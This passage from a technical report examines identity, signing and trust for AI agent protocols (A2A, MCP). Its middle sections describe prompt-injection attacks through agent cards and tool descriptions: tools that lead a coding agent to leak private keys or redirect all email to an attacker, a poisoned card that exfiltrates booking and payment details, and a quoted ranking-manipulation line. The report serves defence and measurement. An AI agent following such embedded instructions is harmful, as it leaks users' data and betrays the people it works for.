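Agents also visit websites that do not use A2A or ANP, such as an online shop or a supplier's portal. Web Bot Auth lets a site find out whose agent is visiting. It is not yet a standard. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), dates from 1 September 2026 and belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards.

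The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a directory at a fixed path on its domain. The agent signs its requests and adds a Signature-Agent header with the location of the keys. The site can then let in a shopping agent it knows while blocking anonymous bots. The site still has to decide whether a particular operator deserves to be let in.

The signature need not cover the whole request. A June version of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) required the agent to sign either the site's name or the page's full address, along with the signature's creation and expiry times, the key's fingerprint and a tag for the signature's purpose. Signing the name or address prevents a site from reusing the signature at a different site. The required minimum did not include the body of the request, so the signature alone might not reveal that someone had changed an amount in an order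 form.

### A valid signature and the right agent

A valid signature on the invoice agent's card is not enough to show that the purchasing agent has found the right agent. The signing key must also belong to the accounting firm, and the firm must be the company the purchasing agent's owner had in mind. The signature must cover everything the purchasing agent acts on, and the key must still be valid. The server that answers must be the one the firm intended.

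**A valid signature doesn't prove that the key belongs to the named party.** A fraudster can write a card with the accounting firm's name in the provider field, sign it with his own key and put the address of his own key file in the header. A client that follows the address will find the key and confirm the signature. A2A's verification rules don't require the key's address to be on the provider's domain. Ghumare therefore treats a signature as proof that the card is intact, and advises clients to decide separately whether they trust the organization behind the key.

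The client can avoid the trap by taking keys only from a store filled in advance or from the domain in the contract. AG2 leaves this choice to the developer, who has to write the function that looks up keys. If that function downloads whatever key the card points to, the developer gains very little from verification.

A key also can't show which agent made a request if several agents share it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

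The proof doesn't establish that the name is the one the client meant. The owner of billings.example can sign a card with his own key, publish the key on his own domain, and pass every check without forging anything, even though the purchasing agent has confused his domain with billing.example.

An exact comparison with the domain on file would stop the impostor, as in the registry search. A new customer has no domain on file, but could rely on a credential from an issuer that has verified the company's identity. A credential that gives only the company's name may not be enough, because two companies in different places can share a name. A registration number and country would tell them apart.

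**Every field the client acts on is signed.** A2A largely meets this requirement because the signature covers the entire card except the signatures field. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the endpoint. If the card is signed, that change invalidates the signature.

But clients also take information from outside the card. A registry may show its own summary and address beside the entry, and a client that reads the endpoint from there is using text the firm never signed. A2A also lets an agent offer a longer card to clients that have logged in, and the signature on the public card doesn't cover the longer one. The signature format also has an optional second header that the signature doesn't cover, so a client that took the key's address from it would be using an address that an attacker could edit.

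The client should use only values from the document it has checked, and check each new document before using it. AG2 does this with the longer card. It also refuses to start a server if it would have to change a setting in a signed card the developer supplied, because the signature would no longer match.

Even a correctly signed card can contain deceptive claims, as *We Have All the Cards* notes.

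An employee who leaves the accounting firm with a copy of its signing key can still sign a card that lists any endpoint he chooses, and nothing in the card will reveal that he did. A2A forbids clients to use a revoked key, but its signing rules don't specify how a client finds out that a key has been revoked. Short-lived keys limit the damage even if nobody warns clients.

When the firm replaces a key, it can sign its card with both the old and the new key until its customers have switched, because A2A allows a card to carry several signatures. AG2 accepts the card if either signature is valid. The former employee's copy of the old key will keep working with each customer until that customer removes the key from its store, even if the firm stopped using it long ago. And if the firm loses its domain, the next owner can publish new keys there.

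**A signed card doesn't prove that the firm still controls the server at the listed address.** The card may be authentic and the address correct even though an intruder has taken over the server. TLS won't reveal the takeover if the intruder also controls the server's certificate. The signature won't reveal it either, because the firm may have signed the card months ago on a different computer.

Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a way to link the card more closely to the program behind it on Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across many machines. When an agent starts, the platform checks which account it runs under and issues it a certificate. A helper program then signs the card with the certificate's key, so a verifier can see that the card came from the approved account. The operator can choose whether a mismatch only triggers a warning or also cuts off the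 agent's network traffic.

Red Hat acknowledges that an attacker could still alter an agent's card during the build process, the series of automated steps that turns source code into a running program. An approved agent would then sign the altered card, and every check would pass. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made during the build, to close this gap.

This approach conflicts somewhat with AG2's advice to keep the signing key out of the serving process where possible. A key kept elsewhere is safer if someone breaks into the server, but a key on the server gives better evidence of which program published the card. An owner could sign with both keys, but the client would then have to require both signatures, since one valid signature is usually enough.

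A fresh challenge may not solve the problem either. Suppose the purchasing agent connects to the fraudster at billings.example instead of the invoice agent and sends him a nonce. He poses as a verifier and sends the same nonce to the real invoice agent, which signs it. He then passes the signature back to the purchasing agent, which now has a fresh, genuine signature from the invoice agent even though it is talking to the fraudster.

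Xu and colleagues say that the signed reply in AgentDID contains the nonce and the credentials. They don't mention the verifier's name, and without it this relay could succeed. Their security proof rules out forged signatures, but a relay uses a genuine one. A did:wba login includes the service's domain in the signed text, so a signature made for one service fails at another. AgentDID could adopt the same precaution.

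### Who should vouch for the key

Each of these remedies needs a starting point that the client already trusts, and the proposals disagree about where it should come from.

Web domains and certificate authorities have the advantage of already existing. The accounting firm owns a domain, software already contains lists of trusted certificate authorities, and a program can obtain a certificate in minutes. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual proposal and not an agreed standard, would extend this certificate infrastructure to agents that create other agents, without new cryptography.

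Zou and colleagues object that a TLS certificate doesn't show who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorized it. They are right, but how much this matters depends on the client. A purchasing agent whose company has a contract with an accounting firm mostly needs to know that it has reached that firm, and the domain name in the certificate is enough for that. A client that wants to know whether a stranger's agent may handle medical records needs much more information.

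Decentralized identifiers are meant to reduce dependence on any one authority, but some still rely on the domain name system. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* points out that this is true of the did:web method, and it is also true of did:wba. The foundation's did:webvh method adds a verifiable history of the key file, so a client can check whether the previous holder of the keys approved a change. A new owner of the domain couldn't fake that approval.

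A central registry can check more than a domain, and it gives owners one place to report a stolen key. But people have to accept the registry first, and everyone has to trust its staff and its signing key. Ghumare expects companies with many A2A agents to build or buy their own registries. Zou and colleagues would allow several registries to form a federation, or a shared ledger to replace a central registry. Each client would still need to know which federation or ledger to trust.

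With independent issuers, a data-protection auditor could vouch for an agent's compliance and a testing laboratory for its skills, without either controlling its identity. Such identities are usually anchored on a blockchain. Zou and colleagues built an earlier system that way but moved away from it because of delays, fees and the need for every participant to share a ledger. Xu and colleagues consider a delay of a few seconds and a fee of less than a dollar practical. That seems trivial for an invoice agent that will run for years, but less so for a company that creates thousands of agents a day and deletes them after each task.

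The deeper difficulty with independent issuers is agreeing on which ones to trust. In 2026 no issuer of agent credentials was widely accepted. According to Zou and colleagues, agents from different organizations can't verify each other because they lack a shared trust anchor. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed products that issue and check agent identities, and found that they use incompatible credential formats and trust roots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

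The three settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish help show where this is a problem. Inside a single organization, one party governs all the agents and can act as its own issuer, as in Red Hat's system. A group of organizations with common rules can agree on a registry. The open internet has no central authority, and it is where an agent is most likely to encounter a party it doesn't know.

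An issuer for agents that tried to fill the gap by copying Let's Encrypt would lack two of its advantages. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in 2015 and helped encryption spread across the web by making TLS certificates free and automatic. Browsers already had lists of trusted authorities, and one authority on those lists vouched for Let's Encrypt, so its certificates worked from the start. Agents have no common list for a newcomer to join.

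Let's Encrypt also checks only whether an applicant controls a domain, which a program can test. It's harder to automate a check that an agent belongs to a registered accounting firm and has permission to pay its clients' invoices. Someone has to examine documents, accept liability for mistakes and charge for the work. An issuer that checked only domains could be as cheap as Let's Encrypt, but its credential would add little to the certificate the firm already has. For now, the firm could collect credentials from several issuers and still meet a customer whose agent recognizes none of them.

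## Authentic descriptions that deceive

Even if the accounting firm's customers agreed on an issuer and every purchasing agent could verify who published a card, the card could still mislead them, because a publisher with a proven identity can write anything in its own description.

An authentic but deceptive description comes from its true publisher, and nobody has tampered with it, so any signature on it is valid. But its text leads the model reading it to choose or do something that the client's owner wouldn't want.

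For example, a rival service at ledgers.example publishes a card under its own name and claims, without evidence, to be the most accurate invoice agent available. A purchasing agent reads the claim and sends its invoices there instead of to the accounting firm. In a worse case, the rival also uses the card to ask clients to attach a list of all their unpaid invoices to every request. If the purchasing agent complies, the rival learns about suppliers it has no business with.

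### Why the text works

When a client looks for an agent, its software collects the candidates' cards and puts their free-text fields into the model's context window, the text the model works from. These fields include the name, the description and the list of skills, which may have sample requests. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes the resulting input as the client's standing instructions, followed by the cards and then the user's request. As with forged labels, the model can't reliably tell the owner's words from a stranger's. It also reads the cards before the client contacts any agent, so a card's publisher can influence a client that never sends its agent a task.

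A description's wording can sway the model without giving it any instruction. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose from a set of agent cards in response to 106 requests for plane tickets. An agent whose description repeated the same text three times won about 90% of the requests. Padding an agent's name had the opposite effect, and the models chose the shorter name 97% of the time.

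A positive description beat a negative one about 98% of the time, though no publisher would write a negative description of its own agent. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the more positive one still won about 84% of the time. These results come from old models and a single kind of task, but a filter that searches cards for commands would not have flagged any of these descriptions.

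Flattering words affect which agent gets the work. An explicit instruction can do more damage because it can also affect what the client does with its other tools and data.

### From tool poisoning to Agent Card poisoning

The security firm Invariant Labs described the problem on 1 April 2025, before A2A existed. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave the name "tool poisoning" to malicious instructions in an MCP tool's description, which the model reads in full but the user usually doesn't see. The firm built a tool ostensibly for adding two numbers, with a description that instructed the model to first read the user's configuration file and private login key and pass their contents in an extra input field.

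Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed the instructions in the description. It asked for the user's approval before calling the tool, but the dialog didn't show the full input, so the user would have thought they were approving a sum.

In a second experiment, the adding tool's description contained a false rule about a trusted email tool on another server. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, but Ghumare uses that name for a different attack, which involves a copied card. The attack works even if the client never calls the hostile tool, so the user may see only trusted tools in the log.

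*MCPTox* (2025) tested how often malicious instructions in tool descriptions work, using tools from more than 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across the models tested, and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini. These rates are for 2025 models and are not a guide to current ones. *MCPTox* also took instructions from an older benchmark for a different kind of injection and put them in tool descriptions. They seemed too weak there, since each was just one piece of background text among many. An attacker therefore has to make the instruction seem relevant to the user's task.

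The same weakness soon appeared in A2A. The talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* warned that a client becomes vulnerable when it inserts an outside agent's card into its own instructions. LevelBlue built a demonstration with four agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies, while the fourth claimed to be good at everything and told clients always to choose it. When asked to convert a pound into dollars, the client's model identified the currency agent as the direct match in its written reasoning, but picked the fourth agent because that agent claimed priority. LevelBlue reports one run on a client it built itself, so the demonstration shows that the trick can work, but not how often.

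By 2026 this attack had its own name. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* simulates a hotel booking in which the client stores the hotel agent's card before a user asks for a room. The model reads the card's poisoned description along with the user's travel and payment details. It sends the whole booking to an outside address, then passes the task to the hotel agent as usual, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. Keysight sells software for testing defences against this attack and does not report how often it succeeds.

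According to *We Have All the Cards*, Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) showed in controlled tests that poisoned Agent Cards can redirect clients to endpoints an attacker controls, and compared ways of detecting such cards. That account gives no rates, so it is evidence that redirection is possible, but not of which clients resist it.

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance agent much like the purchasing agent. The agent uses an outside tool to check suppliers' bank details, and the tool's description contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary. No single step breaks a rule, because the company has approved the tool, the agent is allowed to read invoices, and the receiving server is a permitted destination. Microsoft reports that the technique appeared in 2026 against "a growing range of enterprise agents", but names no victims and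 gives no count.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

*We Have All the Cards*, published in November 2026, is the most thorough study of the problem in A2A. Its researchers sorted the manipulations by their main purpose:

| Purpose | Manipulation | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice of agent | Indirect injection | The card contains an explicit instruction to the client's model |
| | Ranking manipulation | Superlatives and unsupported figures make the agent look like the best choice |
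| | Evaluator manipulation | Text aimed at an automated checker asks for a favourable verdict |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | The card lists skills that are exaggerated or differ from what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Skills look harmless separately but are dangerous in combination |
| | Out-of-context skills | The skills don't fit the agent's purpose, as when a weather agent offers cryptocurrency transactions |
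| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Look-alike or unusual characters disguise the text |
| | Context pollution | A mass of harmless text surrounds the harmful part |
| | URL pivot | A deceptive address or redirect leads to another destination |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory fields confuse the checker |

Some of these are hard to do innocently, such as asking a security checker for a good verdict. Others could be carelessness or marketing, since a publisher may leave out a field by mistake and plenty of honest companies call their product "industry-leading". A checker that looks for all ten will therefore flag some publishers who meant no harm.

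### What 36.1 million domains contained

The researchers requested an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 distinct valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. A stranger could therefore find few agents this way, though the probe would have missed any A2A agents on subdomains or inside company networks.

Two people then read all 310 cards and independently labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten, all disagreements between benign and suspicious, by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. Nobody tested how the agents behaved, so the labels describe only the text of the cards and don't show whether an agent is safe or dangerous.

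Both readers independently picked out the same malicious card, which belonged to emc2ai.io. Its description claimed 94.7% accuracy and unmatched features, and included a sentence about recommending crypto agents that ended "Einstein should be the top recommendation". This is an attempt to influence models that compare agents, similar to the tricks website owners have long used to climb search rankings. It is far less serious than stealing payment details, and the study contains no evidence that the agent harmed anyone.

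### A checker in three parts

The researchers also built SECCARD, a program that examines a card before the client's model reads it. It first checks the card's format and discards any card that lacks one of A2A's required fields.

The next part applies fixed rules. It converts look-alike letters to ordinary ones, then searches for warning signs such as commands, superlatives, mentions of sensitive actions, odd addresses and skills that don't match the description. Each sign adds to a score. A total of 8 or more is rated malicious, 3 to 7 suspicious, and anything lower benign. Because this part doesn't use a language model, no wording can change how it applies the rules, but it also can't interpret what a sentence means. It rated the emc2ai.io card only suspicious.

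The last part is a separate language model used as a judge. It receives the fields most likely to influence a client, enclosed in markers that label them as untrusted. The judge has no tools or memory, so a malicious instruction in those fields can cause a wrong verdict but can't make the judge send data anywhere.

The judge reads at most 6 KB of each card, which covered the full text of more than 95% of the 310 cards. An attacker could place an instruction after the cut-off, where it wouldn't reach the judge but might reach the client's model. The fixed rules might catch this, because they search the whole card and look for unusually long descriptions. A client could also prevent it by refusing cards longer than 6 KB, or by giving its own model only the part the judge has approved.

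### How well the judges did

The study reports results only for the judge, with nine different models in that role. Of the 310 real cards, 28 were suspicious or malicious, and the researchers grouped these as "untrusted". A judge caught an untrusted card if it labelled the card suspicious or malicious, and raised a false alarm if it gave either label to a benign card.

The second test used 60 benign cards and ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation, a method adapted from Li and colleagues. The 60 originals served as a comparison for the 600 altered cards. The third test used 260 synthetic cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them adversarial, so it has no false-alarm rate. In these two tests, a card designed to be malicious counted as caught only if the judge called it malicious, not merely suspicious.

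| Judge | Real cards: caught | Real cards: false alarms | Altered cards: caught | Altered cards: false alarms | Synthetic cards: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
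| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate judge on the real cards, matching the human label on 94.5% of them. It caught 25 of the 28 untrusted cards and raised 14 false alarms. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did better on a simple decision to admit or refuse, making seven mistakes (five missed untrusted cards and two false alarms) to GPT-5.5's seventeen. Flagging fewer cards did more harm on the altered cards, where Gemini missed almost a third of the attacks.

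A judge can also catch every untrusted card by flagging cards too readily. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 caught all 28, but they also flagged almost half of the benign cards.

The false-alarm rates on the altered-card test look too low. The study describes the 60 originals as a random sample of the benign real cards. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about a quarter of all the benign cards, so it would be expected to flag about 15 of the 60, but it flagged only 3. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and most of the other judges also had lower false-alarm rates on the 60. Perhaps these cards were easier, or the two tests differed in some way the study doesn't mention. For GPT-5.5, the 5.0% rate on the full set is safer to plan with than the 1.7% rate on this test, which represents one false alarm in 60 cards.

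Ranking manipulations were the hardest to spot in the synthetic cards. GPT-5.5 caught every indirect injection but only 86% of ranking manipulations, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught only 57% of them. The emc2ai.io card contains this kind of manipulation, which is hard to detect because the judge has to distinguish an attack from advertising.

All these tests used fixed attacks. An attacker who knows which model the client uses as its judge could test a card on the same model and reword it until it passed, so the catch rates against such an attacker would probably be lower.

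### What the false alarms mean for automatic admission

The usefulness of a warning depends heavily on how common bad cards are. If *p* is the share of all cards that are bad, *r* the share of bad cards the judge catches and *f* the share of good cards it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged cards that are bad = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If one card in a thousand is bad, 100,000 cards include 100 bad ones. A judge that matched GPT-5.5's results on the real cards (*r* = 0.893 and *f* = 0.05) would catch about 89 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 99,900 good cards, or 4,995. Only 89 of the roughly 5,084 flagged cards, less than 2%, would be bad.

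| Bad cards among all cards | Bad cards among flagged cards |
|---|---|
| 9% (the untrusted share of the 310) | 64% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

Catching more attacks would barely change this. If one card in a thousand is bad and the false-alarm rate is 5%, then even with a judge that caught every bad card, only 2% of the flagged cards would be bad. GPT-5.5 would need a false-alarm rate below 0.09% for half of its warnings to be correct. A sample of 282 benign cards is too small to demonstrate a rate that low, which would take more than 3,000 benign cards with no false alarms.

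At these rates, the checker would still reduce the share of bad cards from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,900 among those it lets through. How the client should handle the flagged cards depends on how easily it can replace the agents they describe.

A client that needs any competent translator can refuse every flagged card and choose another agent. It will wrongly turn away 5% of honest translators, but the client loses little. The purchasing agent can't choose another accounting firm, because its company has a contract with that particular one. Automatic refusal would stop the invoices over what is probably a false alarm.

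Sending flagged cards to a person avoids that problem, but the reviewer would see about 56 good cards for every bad one and might soon start approving them without much thought. The work is manageable if the client has each card reviewed only once unless its text changes, but much less so if the client meets thousands of new agents a day.

So operators shouldn't give an unknown agent sensitive data solely because the judge found no problems, or cut off a known agent solely because the judge raised a warning. *We Have All the Cards* sets no single rule for admission and lets each operator decide the balance.

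A client can also reduce the harm from the cards it misjudges. In Keysight's simulation, one model had the poisoned card, the user's payment details and a tool for sending data at the same time. If the client chose the agent in a separate step, with no tools or payment details, the model making the choice couldn't follow a card's instruction to send those details. The model that then carries out the task would need to receive the chosen agent's address without the card's text. An agent could still win the task with a flattering description, but requiring human approval for high-impact actions, as Microsoft advises, would limit what a badly chosen agent could do.

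### Are these attacks rare?

A sceptic could fairly say that all this effort targets a threat that rarely occurs. The search of 36.1 million domains found one malicious card, which contained a boast about a crypto agent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no overt tool poisoning in 14,353 MCP servers.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and flagged 47 of them, about 11%, for "tool poisoning". The 47 can't be read as a count of servers with malicious descriptions, because the category also covers tests for tool definitions that change during a session and for fake definitions that a server accepts from outside. Padilla also hasn't yet measured how often each test is right and asks readers to treat the counts as estimates.

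The usual reply to the sceptic is that scans based on fixed patterns miss disguised text. This is a good answer to Kraishan's result, and Kraishan makes the same point. The key sentence of the emc2ai.io card, for example, contains no command and reads like ordinary promotion. The reply is a weaker answer to the 310-card study, because two people read every card, and although they could have missed a clever disguise, they probably didn't miss dozens.

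The 310 agents are too few to show how common malicious cards are. If they were a random sample, finding one malicious card would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.1% to nearly 2%. Attackers also have little to gain from poisoning cards while so few clients look for strangers' agents. The only example so far came from someone seeking recommendations, as one would expect when attention is the main thing to gain. Microsoft's report suggests that the more damaging form has already reached agents inside companies, where a scan of public websites wouldn't find it, but the report gives no cases or numbers, so it's hard to know how much weight this deserves.

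The evidence therefore supports the sceptic about openly malicious descriptions on the public internet in 2026. It is a much weaker guide to what attackers will do once purchasing agents routinely choose suppliers from cards they have never seen before. For a company deciding where to spend money now, keeping payment details away from the model that reads the cards is probably a higher priority than adding a judge that reads every card, and it also protects against malicious text from other sources.

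## Interfaces that change after approval

A client may check a tool's publisher and definition once, find nothing wrong, and then use the tool for months. If the interface changes in that time but keeps its name, the old approval carries over to a version that nobody has examined.

MCP allows this because it doesn't tie a tool's description to a hash or version number, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out. A server that passed an audit in March may behave differently in June. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that users consent to a tool's name, and the server can keep the name and change everything else. Anbiaee and colleagues see the same danger in A2A, where clients also depend on agents that can change later. The problem is older than either protocol. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000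 Amazon Alexa skills whose findings included changes to a skill's back end after approval.

### Rug pulls, takeovers and routine updates

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines a rug pull as a malicious change that a tool's provider makes after the user has consented. The change may affect what the tool does, which data it reads or which permissions it needs.

The best-known case is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. The security firm Koi, which exposed it in September 2025, reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added only one line, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address on a domain linked to the developer. The assistant still reported each email as sent.

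The package was also a spoof. Postmark said that it had not published its MCP server on npm and had no part in this package. A user who had checked the publisher could have avoided the package before it turned malicious.

All 15 clean versions were released within about two days, although Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over many versions. The developer published the package on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September, according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*, which reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day rests on a guess that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove the copies already installed.

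SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* describes how, in June 2026, an attacker changed and republished 143 of the npm packages that make up Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, in under an hour and a half. The attacker used the account of a former contributor. It had been dormant for 16 months, but nobody had revoked its right to publish. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that steals cryptocurrency.

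The attacker added one dependency to the Mastra packages, a copy of a popular date library, without changing Mastra's own code. The packages specified version 1.11.21 of the copy, which was clean, so anyone who audited that version would have found nothing harmful. But the packages also allowed any later compatible version, so npm installed version 1.11.22, which contained malware.

Mastra's genuine releases came from an automated build system and included provenance attestations, which are signed statements of how and where a package was built. The attacker's releases had none, but npm accepted them because Mastra didn't require attestations. SafeDep notes that an installer configured to require them would have rejected all of the attacker's releases.

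A takeover can also affect a single marketplace. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's own channels were fine. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the tampered copy gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden remote connection. It had the same name and publisher as Anthropic's copy, but comparing the two would have revealed the difference.

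Most changes are probably routine updates, but even these can affect security. When a client gives only a name for a new code repository, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private, according to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026). The change was an improvement, but if an operator goes back to version 1.3.0 after a fault, a client that relies on the new default could publish code that was meant to stay private.

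*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured how quickly such updates accumulate. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined what they allow, comparing 228 pairs of successive MCP server releases to find updates that kept every old call valid but added or widened an argument that looked sensitive. It found 84 such changes to tools, in 20 pairs from six servers. Two servers accounted for 62 of them. One added two local file path arguments to 37 tools, and the other added a regional endpoint argument to 15. Because old calls still work after such an update, a developer's tests will usually pass and nothing prompts a review of the new powers.

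### The census of September 2026

Kraishan measured how often servers change what they advertise, using a census of the whole official MCP Registry as of August 2026. The registry then held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things the registry tracks, which are the server's description, its packages and its remote endpoints.

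Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. Silent changes, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed, had occurred on 40.6%. 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their endpoint to a different host while keeping their registry name.

| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
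| Endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Instructions for running the package changed | 311 | 3.5% |
| Transport changed | 84 | 0.9% |
| Package moved to another package registry | 13 | 0.1% |

The 40.6% figure overstates the danger because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, whether the edit corrects a typo or gives the server a new purpose. About nine-tenths of the servers in the silent group had a rewritten description.

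The 370 moved endpoints matter more because a client that looks up one of these names will send its data to a new host, and MCP gives no notice of the move. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were ordinary migrations and doesn't claim that any were malicious. But a company changing its hosting provider and a thief taking over the company's account would leave the same kind of record, so nobody can tell from the registry which happened.

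At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation often describes a server that has already changed. That conclusion applies to someone who installs a server on its first day, when the publisher may still be correcting the entry, but much less to someone who installs it a month later.

The census doesn't measure how often tools changed, because the registry has no field for tool definitions and none of the 72,606 records contains one. It therefore counts a reworded server summary as a change but misses a new input field in that server's payment tool. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked tool definitions directly, in npm packages and in servers hosted on the Smithery platform. The same six kinds of change were the most common in both. On npm, publishers mostly reworded descriptions and added tools, while changes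 to tool parameters were more common on the hosted servers.

Kraishan also scanned source code for security weaknesses. Among 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the share of servers with a finding divided by the share without one. If 8% of the servers without a silent change had a severe finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 20% of the others did.

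This doesn't prove that silent changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan attributes both to careless development. Project size could also contribute. Across the census, servers with more code had more findings, partly because the scanner had more text to search, and larger projects may publish more versions in which something can change. The ratio of 2.96 is not adjusted for a server's size or age.

The scanner also makes many mistakes. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. Precision ranged from 17% for command injection to 93% for dependencies without a fixed version. It was 71% for servers exposed to the network without proper authentication, which make up about 86% of the servers with a severe finding. Such exposure is a real weakness, but it is poor evidence that the owner is planning a rug pull. A silent change is easy to detect, but at best it is a reason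 to look at the server more closely.

### Pinning a definition

A client can detect many of these changes without help from the registry by pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of what the user approved:

1. The client collects everything the approval should cover, such as the tool's name, description, input fields and server address, and puts it into canonical form, as for a signed Agent Card.
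2. It computes a hash of the result and stores it, along with the full text for later comparison.
3. Before a later call, it fetches the current definition and computes the hash again in the same way.
4. If the two hashes match, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the client stops, shows the user what has changed and asks for consent again. If the user agrees, the new hash replaces the old one.

With D₀ for the approved definition and D₁ for the current one, the client makes the call only if

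hash(canonical D₁) = hash(canonical D₀).

In the third step, a client that compares only when its saved tool list expires will miss any change in between. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* showed that a host program can also prepare a call under one definition and deliver it after the server has switched to another. The safest time to compare is therefore just before the client sends the call.

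In the fourth step, the user needs to see the text that the model will read. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model, so the user wouldn't see a new instruction written in them. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* also recommends identifying a tool by its server as well as its name, so that a hostile server can't replace a trusted tool by offering another with the same name.

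A pin protects only what the client includes in the hash. A hash of the postmark-mcp tool definitions would probably have stayed the same, since the developer changed only the code, but a user who had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have been safe. Kraishan advises clients to pin both the package's fingerprint and the endpoint's host the first time they use a server, and to show the user any later change.

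Fixing a server's version number does not always fix the versions of its dependencies. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on a test by the security company Corelight. One of Corelight's MCP servers, set to run a single fixed release, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handles encryption. The program that started the server ignored the project's list of approved dependency hashes and downloaded whatever versions were current. Corelight also reviewed 35 other servers and found a similar problem in the recommended installation of 23 of them.

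Corelight then installed five servers from complete lists of package hashes and turned off their updates. It started them 457 times over two weeks, and their packages never changed. But freezing every package also blocks security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day. Someone has to review the frozen packages and decide when to update them.

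As a compromise, a client could wait a week before accepting a new release, unless the release fixes a known flaw. That would probably have kept out the malicious Mastra packages and the tampered Cursor extension, because others discovered them quickly. A week might not have been long enough for postmark-mcp, whose entry in the OSV database, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the malicious version.

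### Signed and versioned definitions

Pinning shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues propose as an extension to MCP, adds a provider signature covering the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to these requires a new version number and a new signature.

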